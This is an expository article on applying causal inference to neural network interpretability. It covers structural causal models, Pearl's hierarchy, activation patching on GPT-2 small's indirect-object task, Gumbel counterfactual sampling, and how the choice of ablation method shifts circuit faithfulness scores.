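# What intervening on a neural network can and cannot show about its causes

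## Causal questions, transformers and activation patching

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing would affect another. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists developed most of it to answer questions such as whether a drug prevents deaths. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used its methods to find out which internal parts of a neural network cause it to answer as it does.

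Suppose a sick patient would live with a drug and die without it. Statisticians call these her two potential outcomes, and the effect of the drug on her is the difference between them. Nobody can observe this difference, because she either takes the drug or does not, and only one outcome happens. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference. Trying the other option later does not solve it, because by then her condition has changed or she has died. Medical researchers therefore compare groups and estimate average effects. Most of their theory is about when the outcomes of people who did not take a drug can be used to estimate what would have happened without it to the people who did.

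### A model of a drug

A structural causal model is a list of rules for how each variable gets its value. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) define it as having four parts: background variables that come from outside the model, variables inside the model, a function for each inside variable that computes its value from the other inside variables and the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

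Their invented example is a drug for a deadly disease. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance that nobody can see. Of the resistant, 95% have hypertension, and no one else does. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly against hypertension, so 90% of hypertensive patients get it, and 10% of the rest. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

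A hospital would find in its records that 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. The drug appears to save lives because resistance is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Resistant patients tend to have hypertension and therefore to get the drug, and they also tend to survive.

To find the effect of the drug itself, one has to override the doctors' decisions. The do-operator expression do(drug = 1) replaces the rule that determines who takes the drug with the constant 1 and leaves every other rule unchanged. All patients then take the drug, the resistant quarter live and the others die, so survival is 25%. Under do(drug = 0), survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%. Giving the drug to everyone therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points, although in the records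 the patients who took it had a survival rate 42 points higher than those who did not. A randomised trial makes the same kind of replacement in practice by assigning the drug with a coin flip instead of the doctor's judgement.

The hospital could still have reached the right answer without a trial, if it had known how the variables hang together. Among patients with the same blood pressure status, resistance has no further influence on who gets the drug. The hospital can therefore work out survival separately for patients with and without hypertension, and weight the two results by how common each group is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the general formula, which for this case reads

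P(survival | do(drug)) = Σ P(survival | drug, h) × P(h),

where h runs over "hypertension" and "no hypertension". All of the treated hypertensive patients survive, and they represent 23.75% of the population. Of the other treated patients 1.6% survive, and they represent 76.25%. The weighted sum is 25%, the same figure that the do-operator gave.

This is a case of identification, meaning that the evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one answer to the causal question. That answer depends on the assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second model that reproduces the hospital's records exactly, although in that model the drug has no effect on anyone and common causes produce the whole pattern. Collecting more records of the same kind would never distinguish the two models.

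### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, illustrated here with an example in which doctors choose which patients get a drug. Questions of association are about what goes with what, such as how likely a patient is to survive given that she took the drug. In the example, the answer is 74%. Questions of intervention are about the result of an action, such as how many patients would survive if everyone took the drug. The answer is 25%, lower than the first figure because the doctors tended to give the drug to patients who would survive on it. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as how many of the patients who died without the drug would have lived with it. The answer is about 2%, and about 89% of those who survived without the drug would have died had they taken it.

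Data that answer one kind of question do not in general answer the kinds further down this list. The hospital's records were an example of this for association and intervention. Even a randomised trial, which seems to be the best evidence available, can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, the drug does nothing, and half of all patients die with or without it. In the second, the drug saves the half who would have died without it and kills the half who would have lived. In both worlds, a trial would find 50% survival with the drug and 50% without it, however many patients took part. Yet a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first world, and would have lived without the drug in the second. Telling which is true would require giving the same patient the other treatment, and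 as Pearl notes, nobody can rerun a trial on people who have already had the drug.

The general result is the causal hierarchy theorem. For every structural causal model, there is another that produces the same observational data but gives different answers about interventions. For almost every model, there is also one that agrees with it about every possible intervention but disagrees about some counterfactual. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that the extra information needed to go from one kind of answer to the next can grow with the square of the model's size, even for simple models with yes-or-no variables.

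The theorem limits what people can conclude from data alone. Someone who has the functions can compute all three kinds of answer. The percentages in the drug example were calculated this way, although in medicine nobody has the functions.

### What observational studies rely on

When researchers can't run a trial, they use records and assume that three conditions hold. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, describe these assumptions as "often heroic".

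One condition is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who took the drug must have had the same prospects, on average, as those who did not. Suppose doctors also preferred to give the drug to non-smokers, but nobody recorded who smoked. The comparison within each blood pressure group would then be unfair, and the records would not show it. No test of the data can confirm this condition, because that would require knowing how treated patients would have fared without treatment.

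The treatment also has to be well defined. If some patients took 10 milligrams of a drug and others took 100, "the effect of the drug" is a blend of different effects. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, say that the crucial question is whether the versions are similar enough for the blend to mean anything. The problem is worse when the supposed cause is a state of the body rather than something a doctor does. "The effect of hypertension" doesn't specify how the hypertension would be removed. A pill, a diet and an exercise programme might all lower blood pressure by the same amount but affect survival differently, because each also affects the body in other ways.

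The remaining condition, positivity, requires that every treatment being compared occur in every kind of case. It holds in the drug example because one hypertensive patient in ten goes without the drug. If doctors had prescribed the drug to all hypertensive patients, the records would include no untreated ones, and there would be no data to estimate one term in the formula above. Unlike confounding, this problem is sometimes visible in the data.

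An ideal randomised trial meets all three conditions by design, but it still gives the average effect across patients, not the effect on any one of them.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. This vector starts the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

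A layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. To update a given position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, reads from the stream at those positions in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the stream at the given position. If x is the stream before the attention part and h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the outputs of the heads, the stream afterwards is x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … The MLP layer consists of simple units called neurons. It processes each position separately and also adds its output to the stream.

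After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the odds are e^d to 1 in favor of the first token.

A component is a part of the network that a researcher can change separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's whole computation as a causal graph, in which the components carry the influence of the input to the output.

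### One activation patch

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Because it is tiny by current standards, researchers still use it to try out methods. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The network reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple way to get this right is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry it out, which includes 26 attention heads.

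Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task. This figure is probably lower because it counts a success only when the right name beats every other token, including words like "the" and "him". In Wang and colleagues' data, the right name had an average probability of 49%, which left 51% for all other tokens.

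Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the network with its value from another run, then finishes the computation. Here, the clean input is the sentence above, and the corrupted input changes one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The experiment below uses a head in the tenth layer that Wang and colleagues call a name mover, because it attends to the name that should come next and copies it to the output. The logit differences are invented for illustration.

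| Run | Sentence ends with | Output of the head at the last position | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "John gave a drink to" | its own | 3.6 |
| Corrupted | "Mary gave a drink to" | its own | −3.4 |
| Patched | "John gave a drink to" | copied from the corrupted run | 2.2 |

The network gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in the clean run and a lower one in the corrupted run. During the corrupted run, the researcher saves the head's activation at the last position. The patched run uses the clean sentence again and matches the clean run until the tenth layer, where the researcher replaces the head's output in the sum with the saved one. The other 11 heads in that layer work in parallel, so the change does not affect them. The MLP layer that follows and the last two layers recompute their outputs from the altered stream.

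The logit difference falls from 3.6 to 2.2. In the notation of the drug example, the researcher has applied do(head = corrupted value), and the effect is 1.4, a fifth of the 7.0 gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The odds for "Mary" over "John" drop from about 37 to 1 to about 9 to 1. A score that recorded only which name had the higher logit would have shown no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference partly for this reason, and partly because it ignores components that raise both names equally. They also warn that it can improve merely because a patch has lowered the wrong answer's logit, so it is worth looking at the two logits separately.

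Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one is called noising, and it shows which behavior the model loses. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted sentence, inserts an activation from the clean run and sees which behavior returns. Researchers can also insert zero or an average instead of a value from another sentence, which they call ablation. The two-sentence procedure remains standard. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, teaches it as two prompts and three passes through the network.

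Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Both sentences call for a name at the end, so a head that only signals "a name comes next" would have much the same activation in both runs, and swapping it would do little. The sentences are also identical up to the second clause, and a head can't use information from later words, so every activation before the changed word is the same in both runs and patching it does nothing. Researchers repeat the experiment over many components, positions and sentence pairs to map how the difference passes through the network.

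The values 3.6 and 2.2 come from the same network reading the same sentence, with the head unchanged and altered, respectively. No doctor has had such a pair of numbers for a patient, because a patient can't be both treated and untreated at the same time. Which problems in causal inference disappear when a system can be rerun and altered at will?

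## What access to the whole network settles

The fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise for a trained neural network, because the researcher can rerun the network to observe the second potential outcome. Unlike the hospital in the drug example, the researcher also has a complete list of the rules that determine every variable's value.

### The network as its own causal model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe how a transformer fits the definition of a structural causal model. The input text is the background variable, the activations and logits are the internal variables, and the layers with their trained weights are the functions. The arrows of the causal graph follow the order of computation, so a head in layer 10 can affect the MLP in layer 11 but not the one in layer 9. Applying do(head = v) cuts every arrow into the head and leaves the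 arrows out of it intact.

The program code determines which arrows belong in a neural network's causal graph, a question economists can argue about for years when they draw their own graphs. McGrath and colleagues describe the situation as almost the opposite of most causal analysis, because researchers know the causal model with certainty, can read all the variables at once and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly.

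For a given input u, they define the total effect on an output Y of changing an activation Z from z to z′ as

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z)).

If Z already has the value z on this input, setting Z to z changes nothing, and the last term is the ordinary output. Researchers can easily check that the software behaves this way. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a language model to avoid a word can backfire, reports that a rerun with nothing patched reproduced the original probability exactly.

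The formula contains no average over cases. As Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, such a network has no extra randomness inside it, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output. Once a researcher has chosen the network, input, intervention and output measure, she can compute the effect instead of estimating it.

Two of the three conditions for observational studies are also easy to meet, leaving only the absence of unmeasured confounding. The treatment is well defined because a patch is an exact list of numbers, unlike the treatment in a drug study that groups 10-milligram and 100-milligram doses together. Positivity holds because researchers can produce any case they lack.

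### How an intervention removes a confounder

One example is a network with a single input, x, which is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, both copy x. The output is 3 times A and does not depend on B.

| Run | x | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the ordinary runs, the output is 3 whenever B is 1 and 0 whenever B is 0. B therefore predicts the output perfectly without influencing it. The input is a confounder because it determines both B and, through A, the output.

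The hospital dealt with its confounder by comparing patients who had the same blood pressure status. That method fails here because B is always 1 in runs with x = 1, which leaves nothing to compare. A different network whose output was 3 times B would have produced the same ordinary runs, so we could not distinguish the two networks by observing any number of ordinary runs.

Setting B to 0 while x stays at 1 leaves the output at 3, so this one intervention shows that B has no effect. Setting A to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the effect of A is 3. Because the researcher sets B herself, the input can no longer make B and the output vary together, and she doesn't need to know what the confounder was. Every activation follows from the input and the weights, and she has both, so there can be no hidden factor like the drug patients' invisible resistance.

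In real networks, people can make the mistake about B by relying on probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. A probe on B would recover x without error. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Someone with good enough instruments could do it, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents the word. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

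Finding that an effect exists is usually not very informative. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, notes that interventions on single neurons would link each neuron to all those downstream of it, which reproduces the network's architecture. The useful facts are how large the effects are and on which inputs they occur. These facts describe the trained network as it stands. Finding out how it would have turned out after different training requires retraining it.

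### Replaying the random numbers

So far the output has been a set of logits. To write text, a program usually picks the next token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats. In theory, the random numbers can count as further background variables, but an ordinary rerun draws new ones. If the text changes after an intervention, either the intervention or the new draw may be responsible.

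A researcher who saved the random numbers can use them again. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, deal with text for which nobody did. They describe the choice of a token in a way that separates the network's contribution from chance. Each token m has a logit ℓₘ. The program adds an independent random number Uₘ to each logit and picks the token with the highest sum:

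next token = argmaxₘ (ℓₘ + Uₘ).

If the random numbers U come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability softmax would give it, and the U's are the only source of randomness.

Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from a finished text. At each position, they draw the sum for the token that appears in the text from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(ℓₘ). They then draw the sums for all the other tokens from distributions cut off at that value, so that these sums are smaller. Subtracting the logits leaves the noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, and the method draws one of them, favoring the likelier ones, so it can't recover the noise that the program actually used. But the unaltered network always reproduces the original text with the noise the method draws, so if the altered network produces a different text with the same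 noise, the alteration is the cause.

The answer still depends on how we assume the program picks tokens. Suppose a network gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "London" 30% and "Rome" 20%, and the program picks "London". An edit then changes the probabilities to 20%, 30% and 50%. Another standard way to pick a token is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the probabilities, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and take the token whose segment contains it. With this method, whether the program would still have picked "London" depends on the order of the segments.

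| How the program picks a token | Still "London" | "Rome" instead |
|---|---|---|
| Segments in the order Paris, London, Rome | 0% | 100% |
| Segments in the order London, Paris, Rome | 100% | 0% |
| Gumbel noise | 77% | 23% |

If the order is Paris, London, Rome, a draw of "London" means that the random number was between 0.5 and 0.8, and after the edit every number in that range gives "Rome". If "London" comes first, its range is 0 to 0.3 both before and after the edit, so the same number still gives "London". All three programs have the same probabilities as each other, both before and after the edit, so no one could ever tell them apart by drawing new samples. The gap between interventional and counterfactual questions therefore remains even when the network is fully known.

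Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise because it guarantees counterfactual stability, which means that an edit can replace the observed token with another only if it raises the other token's probability by a larger factor. "Paris" could therefore never replace "London" in this example. They acknowledge that other methods have the same property, so their counterfactuals are partly a matter of convention unless the real program samples with Gumbel noise. If someone has kept the sampling code and its random seed, rerunning the code with that seed after the edit gives the answer.

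They used the method to test whether common interventions change only what they are meant to change. One of these was MEMIT, which edits a fact by adjusting the weights of MLP layers. They applied it to GPT2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Others were steering, which shifts activations towards some behaviour, and instruction tuning, which trains the network further on examples of following instructions. For each intervention, the original network continued 500 random Wikipedia openings by up to 25 tokens, and the researchers then generated what the altered network would have written with the same noise.

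These sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre, so a perfectly narrow edit would have left almost all of them unchanged. MEMIT was the most precise intervention, but the two versions still differed by 10–15% in edit distance, which measures how much of one text has to change to turn it into the other. The direct side effects are probably smaller than this figure suggests, because a single different token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so small differences build up. Different text also isn't always worse, and some of the changes after instruction tuning corrected factual errors.

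The edit was also less thorough than intended. The original network had placed the Louvre in Paris in 75 sentences. The edited network moved it to Rome in 54.6% of them and left it in Paris in the rest. Other details changed along with the city. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Without the replayed noise, researchers could not have told such changes from the ordinary variation between two samples.

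### Is a patch an intervention or a counterfactual?

Researchers disagree about which of Pearl's three kinds of question activation patching can answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class it as interventional evidence, which in their view supports claims about how an edit changes some measure over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim, about what the output would have been on a particular prompt, also requires stating what is held fixed. They consider such claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

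Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals suggests that a researcher with access to the whole network can work out what would have happened in a single case. Bleher summarises the procedure in three steps: infer the background variables from what happened, change the variable in question, and compute the consequences. In medicine the first step fails. To say whether a patient who died on the drug would have lived without it, a doctor would have to know whether she was resistant and whatever else decides who survives untreated. For a network that outputs logits, the background is the input text, which the researcher already knows. She makes the change by patching and computes the consequences by finishing the run. In the patching example with Mary and John, the logit difference fell from 3.6 to 2.2. By Pearl's procedure, 2.2 is what it would have been on that sentence if the head had produced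 the other value.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically looking forward and counterfactual ones as looking back at past events. The difference is big for patients, but rerunning a network restores the original conditions completely, so "what would have happened with this change" and "what will happen if I run it again with this change" have the same answer.

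Averages are not a serious obstacle either, because the researcher can look at the effect on every prompt. A patch might raise a score by 2 on half of the prompts and lower it by 2 on the other half, for an average effect of zero. A drug trial would hide this pattern, but the results for individual prompts would show it. The researcher can similarly test whether a set of components was necessary for an output. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a counterfactual claim, meaning that the output would have been different without those components. Testing it takes one run for a given prompt and a given way of removing the components, although the result doesn't rule out other explanations of the behaviour.

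Joshi and colleagues partly share this view. They accept that one can say a different activation would have caused the network to refuse a request in a single run, and they list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. For claims about an activation in a deterministic network, the two coincide whenever the input and all the other functions stay the same.

They are right to demand a statement of what is held fixed, because the answer can depend on it. In the network with units A and B, suppose x is 1 and someone asks what the output would have been if B had been 0. Patching B to 0 while keeping the input at 1 gives an output of 3. Bleher, who wants to consider only states that the network can reach by itself, suppresses neurons by changing the input instead. The only input that makes B zero is x = 0, which gives an output of 0. Both answers are correct, because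 the question doesn't specify whether the input stays at 1.

The disagreement is harder to resolve when a claim is about concepts. Suppose a network refuses a request, and someone claims that it would have complied if it had not classified the request as harmful. The network's code has no variable called "harmful". Imagine a unit whose activation is 1 if a request is either harmful or rude, 2 if it is both and 0 if it is neither, and let the tendency to refuse equal this activation. This request is both, so the activation is 2. Patching in the activation from a harmless, polite request sets it to 0, and the tendency to refuse falls by 2. This is an exact counterfactual about the activation, but if the request had been just as rude and harmless, the tendency would have fallen by only 1. To choose the right patch, the researcher would already have to know how the unit encodes harm, and she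 can't learn that from the list of functions.

Most of the dispute therefore depends on whether a claim is about activations or concepts. Access to the network settles what would have happened in a single case if an activation had been different. But the caution of Joshi and colleagues is justified for claims about concepts, which are what people usually want to know about. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep learning model. We do not yet know when a simple algorithm, stated in terms that people understand, faithfully describes those facts.

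### Limits on what researchers can run

An exact effect on one prompt is a fact about that prompt. As soon as a claim covers prompts that nobody has run, estimation returns, and Asiaee sets out what it requires. The researcher has to state which population of prompts and which interventions the claim is about, draw from them at random and attach a margin of error to the average. For a score between 0 and 1, an average over n random draws is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

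n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 draws, and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of draws in advance. Asiaee offers other intervals for researchers who keep checking and stop when the result looks good. The guarantee also covers only the stated population. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million will probably be missing from 18,445 draws, and it would barely change the average if it did appear.

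Part of the problem with patients returns with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or an email account. To find out what an agent would have done with a different activation, a researcher has to keep everything outside the network the same. The researcher can record the web pages and replies that the agent received and feed them back. This works until the altered agent opens a page or sends an email that the original didn't, because no recorded response exists. A simulated environment that can be reset avoids this problem, but the result then shows only what the agent does in the simulation.

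Even on a single prompt, researchers can try only a tiny share of the possible interventions. Patching every component separately takes one run per component, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small need only 144 runs. But heads can matter in combination, and there are 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. Each head can be ablated or left alone, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ subsets to try, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³. At a billion runs per second, trying them all would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

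The number grows even faster if the researcher asks which groups of neurons affect which other groups, because each neuron can be in the group she alters, the group she watches, or neither. Bleher estimates that N neurons have on the order of 3ᴺ candidate relations, which is about 3.5 billion for only 20 neurons. He limits the size of the groups to keep the search manageable. Others screen components with fast approximations and confirm the most promising ones with real patches. The effects are again estimates until they are confirmed, and the screening may miss a group of heads that matters only in combination.

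A head's output is a vector, and to remove its contribution a researcher has to choose another vector to put in its place. There is therefore more than one way to ablate a head, but all these counts depend on the assumption that there is only one.

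## The choice of replacement value

Leaving a head out still involves choosing a replacement value. The head's output is one term in a sum, so leaving it out is the same as replacing that output with a vector of zeros, which is only one of the possible values. "Remove this head" therefore doesn't specify an intervention until the researcher has chosen the v in do(head = v).

### Five ways to replace an activation

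Let h(x) be a component's activation on prompt x, Y(x) the network's ordinary output, and Y(x, a) its output when the researcher sets that activation to a. Researchers commonly use five kinds of replacement.

| Ablation | Replacement for h(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | E[h(X)], the average over a set of prompts | What happens if it keeps its usual output but stops responding to the prompt? |
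| Noise | h(x) + Z, where Z is random with average zero | What happens if its signal becomes less reliable? |
| Resample | h(X′), where X′ is another prompt | What happens if it responds to a different prompt? |
| Optimal | a* = argminₐ E[L(Y(X, a), Y(X))] | How well can the rest of the network do if the component always produces the same value? |

Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning for an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. A head may produce nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may have adapted to that vector during training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average μ and a deviation δ(x) that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). The practical versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group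 of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation, and its conclusions apply only to removing a head's entire output.

Researchers who use noise often add it to the vectors of the input words, not to a component deep in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with even slightly less noise than in the original experiments, the network can still recover the right answer.

In resample ablation, the other prompt can be drawn at random from the same set, or it can be a counterpart that differs from x in one chosen respect, as in the patch with Mary and John.

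*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed the last method in the table. L measures how far the altered output is from the ordinary one. Li and Janson use KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. No formula gives a*, so they start from the average activation and adjust it step by step until the loss stops falling.

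### A case in which the methods disagree

Take a network whose output is |h − 4|, where h is 2 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half. The ordinary output is always 2. On a prompt with h = 6, the methods give these results:

| Ablation | Value inserted | Output | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | +2 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Resample | 2 or 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 2 or 6 (a tie) | 2 | 0 |
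| Noise of ±1 | 5 or 7 | 1 or 3 | 0 |
| Noise of ±3 | 3 or 9 | 1 or 5 | +1 |

Zero ablation suggests that the component normally lowers the output by 2, mean ablation that it raises the output by 2, and resampling that it has no effect. More data would not resolve this difference, because we already know the formula, both values of h and how often each occurs. All three results are correct. Resampling shows that switching h between 2 and 6 does not change the output. Zero ablation shows that setting h to 0 does change it, and mean ablation shows what happens when h is fixed at 4, a value it never takes without intervention.

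"The effect of the component" is as ill-defined as "the effect of hypertension", because it doesn't specify what replaces the component. "Ablating the head" could mean many different patches, each of which is a well-defined treatment.

The researcher is still better off than an epidemiologist, because she can run each version of the intervention separately. But she can't learn from the results which version she meant to test, so she has to state her estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to measure. Naming a method is not always enough. An average over IOI sentences still contains the information the network uses to predict that a name comes next, while an average over all kinds of text might not.

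### How far circuit scores moved

A common test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For the IOI circuit, the score is the remaining logit difference as a percentage of the whole network's. Wang and colleagues reported 87% using mean ablation.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such scores owe to the method. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices. They then retested the IOI circuit with different combinations, and some scores came out above 100% or below 0%:

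- Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. A component feeds many later ones, and ablating one connection changes what only one of them receives.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for single connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of at selected positions, consistently lowered the score.

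The combination that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit used single connections and specific positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole network did.

The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the whole network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the network's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged the differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead. They also found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can conceal a poor match on individual prompts.

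Another of their cases shows that two methods can measure very different things. The language model Pythia 2.8B has to name an athlete's sport, which is always football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation of the entire network, it is right about a third of the time, as if guessing. With resampling, it is never right, because the replacement values always come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and the network names that sport. The circuit for this task also scored 0% under resampling and far better under mean ablation. This doesn't refute the study that proposed the circuit, whose purpose was to find where the network recalls the fact, not a complete circuit.

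To test whether the scores disagree only because trained networks are messy, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that had not been trained. A compiler called Tracr had translated short programs into their weights, so the algorithms were known exactly. One of these programs reports, at each position in a string of letters, what share of the letters so far are x's. For "y, x, z, x, w" the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

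One of the network's connections, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every string of a given length, so resampling replaces them with identical values and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation removes the position information, which changes the output. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

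An earlier study had tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the searches used resampling, and none had fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues tested versions that worked on single connections against the resampling circuit, and all three scored perfectly. They conclude that the prompts alone do not define a task, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation is the right choice if the IOI circuit is meant to include the parts that make the network predict a name. Mean ablation is better for studying how the network picks the right name, taking for granted that a name comes next.

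### Resampling or the best constant?

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching in activations from a second prompt, because this lets the researcher choose which information changes. In their example, a network should complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian version of the prompt reveals the parts that track the language. Zero ablation would disturb both kinds of information at once. Activations from a real run also tend to keep the network closer to its ordinary internal states.

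Li and Janson object that inserting information about another prompt is different from removing information. They use "deletion" for the loss of what the component conveyed about the prompt, and "spoofing" for cases where the replacement conveys something false, as it did with the athletes' sports. Suppose a network has only two possible prompts and gives the right answer to each a probability of 100%, relying entirely on one component. If the component conveyed nothing, a reasonable output would be 50% for each answer, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the activation from the other prompt, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the divergence is infinite.

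Matched prompts reduce the problem, but someone has to write them for each task, and general behaviours may have no suitable counterpart. A matched prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value may still contain useful information.

Optimal ablation is meant to isolate deletion. The argument for it is short. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always has the value a. Any method that picks its replacement A without looking at the prompt has an expected loss of

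E[g(A)] ≥ minₐ g(a) = g(a*),

because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it. This covers zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from random prompts. None of them conveys more about the prompt than the constant a* does, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above g(a*) to spoofing.

One study measured the effect of ablating each of the 156 attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Its matched prompts replaced the original names with other names chosen at random.

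| Replacement | Average KL divergence | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.59 |
| Random prompt | 0.0559 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.83 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.91 |

For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was only 11% of the effect of zero ablation and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. It was 89% of the effect of a matched prompt, so the large gap between the average effects of optimal ablation and matched prompts must come from a minority of components. The ranking of components matters as much as the size of the effects, and zero ablation would give a rather different list of the most important components than matched prompts would.

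The choice can also change where a fact seems to be stored. Li and Janson hid the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" from GPT-2 XL, then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last word. When they hid the subject with an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. When they used noise, no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%.

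The weakness of optimal ablation is that it searches for the value that makes the damaged network work best. Li and Janson acknowledge that such a value might activate a mechanism the network did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But Wang and colleagues found backup heads for the IOI task itself, so redundancy is more common than they assume. The best constant also changes with the prompts, the measure of loss and the other components ablated at the same time, which makes the method impractical for searches that test connections one at a time. And if a component produces the same indispensable vector on every prompt, optimal ablation leaves that vector in place, so the component appears to have no effect.

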